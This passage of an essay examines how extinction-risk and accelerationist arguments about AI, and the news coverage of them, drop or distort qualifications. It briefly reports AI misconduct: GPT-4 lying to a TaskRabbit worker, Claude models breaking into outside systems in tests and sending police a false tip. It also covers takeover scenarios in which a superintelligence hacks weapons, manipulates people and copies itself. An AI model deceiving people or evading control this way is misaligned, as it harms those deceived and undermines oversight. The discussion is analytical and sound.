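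The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more openly political. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This explicitly puts the burden of proof on the builders. The preamble mentions unemployment and the loss of freedom as well as extinction. Signing the statement therefore shows support for a ban until those two conditions are met, and a person may have signed out of concern for jobs. A campaign that later cited it as evidence that extinction is likely would misrepresent what its signatories agreed to.

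### Campaign pages

Some material for the public states its limits clearly. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* describes four ways in which AI could wipe out humanity and says that the goal isn't to show that any of them is likely, "only that they are likely enough to take very seriously". The careers organization 80,000 Hours made a video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book and turned the book's title into a question, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. The video's references include the essay by Barnett and colleagues.

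PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Its *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* relies on quotations from well-known people. A Turing Award winner says that rogue AI "may be dangerous for the whole of humanity", Stephen Hawking says that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Yudkowsky says that if we go ahead, "everyone will die". These are three very different claims, and a reader who thinks the speakers agree will probably remember Yudkowsky's. The Turing Award winner also proposed banning autonomous systems "beyond the abilities of GPT-4", a level that AI companies passed long ago. Humanity's survival since then doesn't prove him wrong, because he said only that rogue AI "may" be dangerous.

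The Center for AI Safety was more careful in its 2023 statement than in recommending the book. Its *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* calls the book a "distillation of decades of research" on why building superintelligence "would lead to human extinction". This presents a disputed forecast as a research finding, which is the fault that Manski describes.

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* shows both habits. The institute calls the date of superintelligence "highly uncertain" and says it wouldn't be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. It gives no range for what happens afterward, stating that the default consequence "is human extinction". MIRI has far less evidence about the outcome than about the date, for which it can at least look at past progress in AI. The extinction claim would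 have been accurate if it had started with "MIRI's researchers believe that".

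## How accelerationist writing presents safety as settled

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster and that calls to slow it do harm. They can sound as certain of safety as Yudkowsky and Soares do of extinction. Their best-known texts are by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Near the start of *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." He hedges about the benefit but not the danger. When his firm introduced a podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), it said the article "aimed to dispel fears over AI's risks".

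The essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts the fifth and dismisses the other four as "not actually real". On extinction, he argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because it isn't alive, it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone. He calls the idea that it could "a profound category error". He also argues that people who predict extinction have no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near.

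He also attacks their motives, saying that some are sincere believers, some stand to profit from regulation, and the movement as a whole is a cult. He concedes that this isn't enough to refute them. The same argument would count against him, since he writes that his firm is "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as it can.

### The argument as numbered premises

Andreessen gave a somewhat different version of his case on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break that version into premises, including some he left unstated. These are the premises that bear on whether the fear of extinction is scientific, with the study's numbers.

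| No. | Premise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| P7 | Arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence offer nothing anyone can test | Stated by Andreessen |
| P8 | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science | Stated by Andreessen |
| P9 | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | Stated by Andreessen |
| P10 | The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary | Inferred by the researchers |
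| P11 | The arguments contradict themselves, since they imagine an AI able to destroy the world that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail | Stated by Andreessen |
| P12 | An argument that contradicts itself can't be sound science | Inferred by the researchers |
| P13 | Arguments that are both untestable and contradictory are unfounded speculation | Inferred by the researchers |

"Unfounded speculation" is therefore the researchers' wording for a step they think his argument needs, and he may never have used the phrase. P12 is harmless, but the argument depends heavily on P10, because calling the other side's claim extraordinary shifts the burden of proof to them. Someone worried about AI could call it extraordinary to claim that people will keep control indefinitely of machines far more capable than they are.

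P7 is only partly right. Nobody can refute an undated prediction that AI will one day kill everyone, because the day can always lie ahead. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, which would be refuted if people built a superintelligence and survived. It is fair to object that this test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one, but that is different from objecting that the claim is untestable. Other parts of the argument can be tested sooner. The forecasters in the eight-week debate found questions that will have answers by 2030. AI companies have also set thresholds for dangerous abilities in an attempt to define when danger is near, which Andreessen complained in 2023 that nobody had done.

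P11 confuses ability with purpose. A good tax lawyer understands what a law was meant to do and still uses the loophole. An AI could likewise be brilliant at achieving a goal that its developers specified badly or never intended. The objection works only against stories in which a superintelligence causes a disaster because it is too stupid to understand an instruction.

### From "unscientific" to "safe"

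If all seven premises are true, it follows that the arguments for extinction are bad science, but not that AI is safe. Similarly, an astrologer's forecast of rain is worthless, but that is no reason to expect dry weather. To get from P13 to "AI will not destroy the world", a reader has to add the unstated premise that people can treat a danger as unreal until someone has demonstrated it scientifically.

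Andreessen doesn't apply the standard of testability to his own claims. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the technology's "single greatest risk" and wants the West to act on it at once, but this is also a forecast, and he doesn't say what would show it to be wrong. His claim about safety is no easier to test than the claims he rejects, because only human extinction could refute it and no one would survive to observe that.

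A claim that the risk is low needs its own evidence, and the category-error argument is Andreessen's only direct attempt to provide any. The argument assumes that AI would have to "want" to harm people in order to do so. A chess program isn't alive either, but it reliably defeats people who try to stop it from winning. When Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the owners had the same problem whether or not Claude wanted anything. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, points out that it describes AI as mere code in this passage but as "infinitely compassionate" a few pages earlier. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen never gives a reasoned answer to the question.

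The dismissal also covers only part of the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extinction caused by AI pursuing goals that conflict with human interests from extinction caused by people through accident or misuse. The paper cites researchers who easily repurposed an AI built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

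Andreessen rejects the first route but largely concedes the second, since he agrees that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments. His remedies are existing criminal law and the use of AI for defense, and he thinks "there's no question a world infused with AI will be much safer". That isn't certain, because defense doesn't always keep up with attack, and a law against making a bioweapon is little use after someone has released one. His confidence that AI will not destroy the world therefore depends on defenders winning, which he doesn't argue for in the essay.

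### Whether earlier technologies are a fair guide

Much of the essay's reassurance comes from history. Andreessen writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet all set off moral panics, and he recommends the Pessimists Archive, which collects old warnings of this kind. He admits that many technologies have also done harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

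This deserves some respect as an argument from base rates. Every prediction that a machine would end the world has so far been wrong, and a person who ignored them all would have done well. Anyone who says AI is different should have to explain why.

The historical record can prove little about extinction. Suppose historians count 100 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and treat them all as comparable to AI. If each had carried a 3% risk, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). So the count alone can't comfortably rule out a 2 or 3% risk from the next one. Even this gives the count too much weight, because historians in any surviving civilization would find no extinctions in their past, however lucky they had been.

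An archive of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology, and where those people appear in the archive. Some warnings about asbestos, leaded gasoline and damage to the ozone layer turned out to be right. To use past warnings as evidence, someone would have to list warnings without regard to how they turned out, then count how many came true and check whether informed people had made them.

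History is a better guide to smaller harms, which have happened often enough to count. Andreessen has a stronger case about jobs, since he can point out that after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world in late 2019 had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He overreaches when he concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", because he is extending a record of machines that took over some human tasks to machines that might take over all of them.

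Andreessen's hopes for AI also weaken his comparison with earlier technology. In the essay, he calls AI "a computer program like any other" but also considers it probably more important than electricity. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) expects "an intelligence takeoff". If AI can do much more for people than radio could, the history of radio shows less about AI's dangers.

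### Whether people can correct failures in time

Nearly every reassuring account depends on people noticing problems and fixing them before the damage is permanent. LeCun's version in *Why They Disagree* is more detailed than Andreessen's. He expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go. He compares this to turbojets, which he says engineers made safe by refining them over decades, without first working out a general theory of safety. If some AI systems go rogue, he argues, people can use the good ones against them.

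Roman Yampolskiy answers that a risk of extinction allows no second chance. Both researchers regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they trace their disagreement to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irreversible damage.

Observations can bear on the first two questions. LeCun's case would be stronger if developers regularly caught serious faults in weaker models and the fixes still worked in stronger ones, or if AI monitors reliably stopped more capable systems from breaking rules. Slow detection counts against it. More than two months passed before the Philadelphia police learned that Claude had sent them a false tip. Nothing terrible happened in the meantime, but a plan to correct mistakes depends on having enough time to find them.

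### What a delay would cost

Andreessen mostly argues in the June essay that AI is safe, but in the manifesto he argues that slowing it down kills people. He writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He starts with the modest claim that AI "can save lives", and mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. In the next paragraph, he changes "can" to "will" and extends the claim to any slowdown.

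The manifesto doesn't claim to be research. Most of its statements start with "We believe", and it ends with a reading list of "patron saints" instead of detailed endnotes. Manski's complaint about advocacy presented as science therefore fits the June essay better, because that essay faults its opponents for being unscientific. But the manifesto doesn't give the number a reader would need to judge whether delay causes deaths.

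A rough calculation shows how much the number matters. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *d* the number of lives lost because useful AI arrives a year late, and *r* the amount by which that year reduces the probability of extinction. Counting only people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

*r* × *N* > *d*

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent 1% of them, the threshold would be 0.0075 percentage points.

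So the argument for speed depends on an estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept a year's delay that removed less than a tenth of it, even on the most optimistic view of what AI can cure. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% couldn't accept that delay even if it removed all of the risk, because that would save fewer than 800,000 lives on average. Andreessen's conclusion follows easily for a reader who already believes that AI is safe.

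The best case for speed can be made without calling anyone a murderer. If less careful developers carried on and took the lead, a pause might not reduce the risk at all, and even a few deaths caused by the delay would then outweigh its benefits. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, a ten-year delay would also leave output about 9% lower in every later year. That loss would matter most to poor countries that can't yet afford good hospitals. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of new technology keep only about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. This supports the claim that the public would share in the gains from AI, but it doesn't show how large those gains would be.

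Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the delay, so researchers have to estimate the number. They would need a treatment that demonstrably saves lives, evidence of how much sooner AI made it available, and an estimate of how much of that time a particular rule would take away. The time lost varies a great deal. A limit on the largest general-purpose models might not affect specialized medical AI, and even a drug that AI designs in a day has to go through clinical trials.

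404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, stretched the claim further, since the manifesto refers to "deceleration" and not every regulation slows AI down. The article also connected Andreessen with "e/acc", an online accelerationist group whose label he had put in his Twitter handle.

### Rules that come too early

Accelerationists also worry that governments may write bad rules for technologies they know little about, a concern that doesn't depend on AI being safe. The manifesto's best example is nuclear power. Andreessen blames its limited spread on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until it is shown to be safe. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Researchers can check at least part of that claim by comparing deaths from nuclear accidents with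 deaths from the air pollution of the coal plants that ran instead.

His other example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to Andreessen, reformers wanted it to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks took over the process and are now much larger. He expects large AI companies to use safety rules against startups in the same way. This is plausible, and Anthropic did call for disclosure rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. But comparing banks before and after a law doesn't show how large they would have become without it. Evidence from places that adopted similar rules at different times would be more convincing, especially if fewer new companies entered the market wherever the rules came first.

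Andreessen's essay ends with a political program in which companies build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers, and the West beats China. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and that Andreessen would appear at Schumer's next forum on AI. In January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode on his later manifesto.

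### The claim that AI's future is fixed

The manifesto quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that the future is "open, not predetermined". Two years later, the founders of Mechanize, who also wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", argued for faster AI on the opposite assumption. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. It argues that machines that fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created", and that people can choose only whether to speed up their arrival.

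Barnett and colleagues support this with cases of simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found a civilization that had developed cities, irrigation, taxes and professional armies without contact with Europe. They also list failed attempts to control technology, such as censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on encryption in the 1990s.

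Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but it is much weaker evidence about whether governments can stop everyone. On that question, the founders rely on the failed bans, and they have to explain the ones that worked. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good. They write that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they discount it because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to bring a competitive advantage.

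Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because any technology that people have successfully restricted can be said to have had a substitute or not to have mattered enough yet. Barnett and colleagues, who made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, could answer it by naming in advance a restriction on AI that would prove them wrong if it lasted, say, twenty years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change, and a dispute over which historical cases count fits that description well.

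Even if the founders are right that AI is inevitable, that doesn't make it safe. The essay never discusses extinction, and a reader could accept all of its history and still conclude that humanity is doomed. *Water Above the Ocean*, one of the replies, accepts that technology largely determines how societies develop and presents this as alarming. If governments no longer needed their citizens' labor, the citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

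The founders call full automation desirable, mainly because it could bring medical cures and an age of invention. They say the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs", but the only cost they consider is the displacement of human labor. They concede that people can delay a technology. A delay could matter if it let safety research catch up. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

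Accelerationists disagree about where faster AI development will lead. Andreessen says AI will bring record job growth, while Barnett and colleagues expect it to take over virtually every job and welcome that. These predictions can't both be right, but Andreessen and Barnett's group both recommend going faster. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, but in a discussion under *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one commenter recalled that the founders held similar views well before they started the company. Another participant thought that Barnett's prediction had stayed much the same but that his view of what to do about it had changed.

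### Skeptics who want more regulation

Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction are not accelerationists. Axios observed that accelerationists and people who want a pause both believe AI is powerful enough to decide civilization's fate, while critics, many of them academics, dismiss both positions as hype. These skeptics often want stricter rules for the AI that companies already sell.

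Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, examined three arguments that skeptics of AI's existential risks make in the media. They restated each argument as premises and a conclusion, and warned that their versions may not match what any particular skeptic thinks. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce those risks.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The researchers found little evidence for this. They note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. A few such examples can't show how attention works in general, and the researchers conclude only that the claim is largely unsupported.

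According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness or malice, so society should work on those instead of studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" covers every bad decision that leads to a disaster, the argument is trivially true. Finding out which decisions are dangerous may still require studying takeovers.

The views of accelerationists and skeptics are closest in the argument from checkpoints, which relies on people having several chances to step in. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, switch it off, or avoid automating the whole economy. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this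 happening?" By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

Having several checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of the five has a 50% chance of stopping a disaster and they work independently, a disaster gets past all of them about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If commercial pressure or a very capable AI would defeat all five together, the figure is 50%. Swoboda and colleagues doubt even the first checkpoint, because developers may not recognize a dangerous system in advance and have strong reasons to keep going. None of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023.

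The skeptics and the accelerationists disagree about whether humanity can choose not to build something. Pinker's advice assumes that it can, but Barnett and colleagues deny this. Andreessen also thinks a ban would take totalitarian force. A reader who agrees with Barnett and Andreessen on this and still expects AI to be safe has to rely on the later checkpoints, when the superintelligence already exists.

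Swoboda and colleagues think those later checkpoints are the weakest because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone reached the off switch. But they infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence. The first system to outdo human scientists might be much weaker than that definition implies, and might still need people to run its power stations for years.

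## How news coverage removes the qualifications

Few people read Andreessen's essay or MIRI's numbered premises. They hear about such arguments from journalists, who decide what to report and how to fit it into a headline.

Manski's example of media overreach is a front-page *New York Times* article from July 28, 2010, "The Case for $320,000 Kindergarten Teachers". In it, the economics columnist David Leonhardt reported that six economists had valued an outstanding kindergarten teacher at about $320,000 a year. The figure was the present value of the extra money a whole class could expect to earn over their careers, or $16,000 per child in a class of 20. Leonhardt called the findings "fairly explosive" and recommended paying the best teachers more.

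The economists had presented the work at a conference only the day before. According to Manski, the public could see nothing but their slides, the last of which gave the $320,000 figure in a bullet point. The estimate may well have been right, but readers could not check it because the slides did not explain the data and assumptions behind it. Other education economists had had no chance to respond. Leonhardt mentioned that the study was "not yet peer-reviewed", but he drew policy advice from it anyway.

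Manski recommends that journalists check whether and how researchers express uncertainty, and be deeply skeptical of those who express none. He also recommends consulting reputable researchers who aren't closely associated with the authors. He would like journalists to wait for peer review too, but he warns that reviewers sometimes pass weak studies or favor papers whose conclusions they like. Much of the news about AI risk starts with a company's web page or a social media post, which no journal reviews, so reporters have little besides the first two checks to rely on.

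### Exaggeration that starts before the newsroom

Journalists often get blamed for exaggerations they copied from someone else. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. For example, a newspaper might report that wine causes stress when the paper found only that stress and wine drinking go together.

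| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues give an odds ratio of 20 for correlations presented as causes. A share of 81% is odds of about 4.3 to 1, which is roughly 20 times the odds for a share of 18%, about 0.2 to 1. A hurried reporter could easily turn this into "20 times as likely", although 81% is only four and a half times 18%.

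The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate, in which case the reporters would have done so anyway. Still, most reporters didn't exaggerate when the press release accurately described the paper.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. News stories exaggerated claims about causes 82% of the time when the press release had done so and 16% of the time when it hadn't, which was almost identical to the earlier result. The result for animal research was also similar (72% and 9%), but the pattern disappeared for advice (49% and 60%). Bratton and colleagues suspect that the cause was their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study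 linked chocolate to less disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as exaggerated advice.

Press officers may exaggerate because they think it gets attention. In the 2014 study, press releases with each kind of exaggeration made the news about seven percentage points more often, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Sumner and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was little evidence that exaggeration increases coverage. Treating this as proof that it doesn't would be the error Manski calls illogical certitude. For causal claims, the data were consistent with anything from 9 percentage points less coverage to 22 points more, and exaggerated releases made the news more often in all six comparisons in the two British studies. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times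 as likely to make the news.

Press officers have less reason to fear caveats. Press releases that qualified a causal claim made the news 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those that didn't, though few releases contained caveats. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues went on to study press releases from scientific journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), and found a broadly similar link between exaggerated releases and exaggerated news.

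These studies are about health research, and their percentages may not apply to AI. But one of the best-known stories about a deceptive AI also lost a qualification before it reached the press. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Many people retold this as an AI thinking of hiring a human, finding one and tricking him, all on its own.

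A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. GPT-4 did write the lie, so the test is reasonable evidence that it could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but poor evidence for the frightening claim that it could have planned and carried out the scheme alone. OpenAI's short description left out what the researcher did, so a journalist who copied it faithfully would still have misled readers.

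### Three posts about extinction

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him, though the three made different claims.

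| Writer | Job | Claim | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining researcher who had just resigned | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI could kill all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | AI developers believe it could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Could happen in the next few years | None |

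Hubinger presented his number as a personal view ("I personally think") and qualified it in a way that much of the coverage left out. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Marks wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

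News outlets disagreed even about simple facts. Most dated Coxon's posts to Tuesday, but Nolan gave Monday and Fox Business gave Sunday. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic "after a three-year stint", although he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had spent four months at Anthropic. TechSpot (2026) reported that he moved there in July, which would make it about two months.

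### How the headlines recombined the posts

The day after the resignation, Leong (2026) published *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, whose headline combined details about two different men. Coxon had quit, but he wasn't a safety researcher, and his deadline was the end of this decade. Hubinger does work on safety, and his ten-year timeframe, counted from September 2026, ends in 2036, but he hadn't quit. The headline also left out his 10% estimate. Leong correctly attributed the estimate to him further down, so only people who read past the headline could begin to tell the two men apart.

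Calling a pretraining researcher a "safety researcher" affects how much weight readers give the warning. The label suggests someone whose profession is estimating danger, while a pretraining researcher helps make models more capable. But readers might also expect a safety researcher to sound worried, so in one respect the mistake made the story seem less surprising than it was.

The headline's "could" fits almost any probability, whereas "over 10%" at least has a lower limit.

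Other outlets combined the posts differently. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* kept Hubinger's 10% but called him a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. The headline opens with "Shut It Down" in quotation marks, as though he had said it, but the phrase appears in the article only in a reader's joke that if AI gave billionaires' money to the poor, someone would find a way to shut it down. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* joined Coxon's "could kill us all" to Hubinger's ten years and printed the result as a quotation. TechSpot attributed two of Marks's claims to Coxon, that extinction could come within a few years and that senior staff worry more.

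Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that all three men had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had given that timeframe. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs until 2036. A reader who applies his 10% estimate to four years instead of ten will think he expects disaster much sooner than he does.

Coverage also changed Coxon's claim in a less obvious way. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoted him accurately, but the headline presented his report of other people's beliefs as his own prediction. He very likely shares the belief, but the evidence for the two claims is very different. When Hubinger, Marks and a third colleague, Joe Benton, confirmed what Coxon had written, they provided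 good evidence that some people who build AI think it could kill everyone, but almost none that it will, since Hubinger didn't explain how he arrived at 10% or how people would die.

News coverage also made Hubinger's remarks about Anthropic's plans more definite. He wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Leong wrote that it was not on track. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described the company as "not on a path to finding one" and overstated Hubinger's role by calling him "a serving executive".

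A few headlines from one week can't show how often news outlets make such mistakes, and several outlets made none. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified Hubinger as a current employee and kept the word "personally". Gulf Daily News, drawing on BBC interviews, reported in its second sentence his view that present models carry a low risk. Despite its other slips, The Next Web explained the number most clearly, calling it "a personal estimate, not a company forecast" and adding that such probabilities aren't measurements.

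### What reporters could check

Manski's first remedy would have helped with Hubinger's post, which contained qualifications, but it helps less with Coxon's, which had few. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring warnings and no proposal for a new law. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon revealed no "non-public information" about either company.

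Axios nevertheless called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline of its interview with him. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. A reader who saw only "whistleblower" would probably assume that he had exposed something the company had already done.

Manski's other remedy, asking unconnected researchers, was of limited help. The BBC asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, and she said she was "shocked" by the posts. But the remarks newspapers quoted were about why anyone would write them, not whether 10% was reasonable.

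The computer scientist Cal Newport did address the substance. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the systems people fear are a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run unsupervised for long periods. In his view, companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. The 3-SAT result that Anthropic published a month later makes it harder to defend the claim that their abilities are limited, though taking over the world would require much more than solving a mathematics problem.

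Newport's suggestion about dangerous agents is the kind of specific proposal that Forlini found missing from Coxon's posts. But Newport's headline is misleading, because nobody at Anthropic had threatened anyone, and Marks had said explicitly that he wasn't speaking for the company. Newport also writes that the researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but no such statement appears in the posts he quotes. Coxon had just stopped, and he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

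### Whether the warning was marketing

Hall thought some of the messages could be "PR and marketing", because both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios reported that critics suspected two motives, advertising the company's product and getting rules that favor it over competitors. The same motives can lead a company to publicize alarming test results.

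Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is good evidence against the simplest version of the marketing charge, though it rests on his own account. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, which is unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

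Forlini reported that Coxon "gave up his shares" and that this shielded him from the accusation of profiting. She didn't mention the OpenAI stake. Coxon also had no vested Anthropic shares to give up, only the prospect of receiving some if he stayed. Giving up that prospect was still a real sacrifice, and an accurate account would have been nearly as impressive.

Coxon's finances are not evidence about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic. But Hubinger had told the public that his employer had no plan for controlling the product it hoped to build, which would be a strange claim to make in an advertisement. Hall said she would "plead with investors not to invest" in a company with such values. If many investors agreed with her, the posts would have cost Anthropic money. Axios reported that people were split over whether Hubinger's post was calculated fear marketing or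 a communications disaster.

Newport offers a third explanation, that the researchers are sincere and driven by an ideology that treats superintelligence as a god. None of the three explanations shows whether the warning is true, and neither does the *Nature* editorial's point about who benefits from fear of AI.

### How repetition adds apparent evidence

Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* that Coxon's post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning. The count was still rising. Axios gave 115 million in its interview with him, and Forlini gave more than 150 million on Thursday afternoon. The Associated Press reported that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. Some of those who read it will also have thought it was nonsense.

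Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's post spread so much further than earlier warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is a complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products". A post about everyone dying was likely to spread further. Lichtenberg also points to timing, since by September many Americans were already angry at AI companies over data centers and electricity prices.

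His other explanation is the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Hearing a claim makes people find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often and find it more plausible too. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

A related process, the information cascade, can mislead people who are reasoning carefully. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks a news outlet is twice as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report should raise the probability to about 18%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9. Ten reports based on separate investigations would double the odds ten times, to 1,024:9, or about 99%. But if all ten outlets are repeating the same post on X, the later reports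 add little evidence, and the probability should stay near 18%.

Most of the coverage of Coxon was of the second kind, since it drew on the same few posts. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". The wisdom of crowds depends on their members judging separately, and without that independence the result is a cascade.

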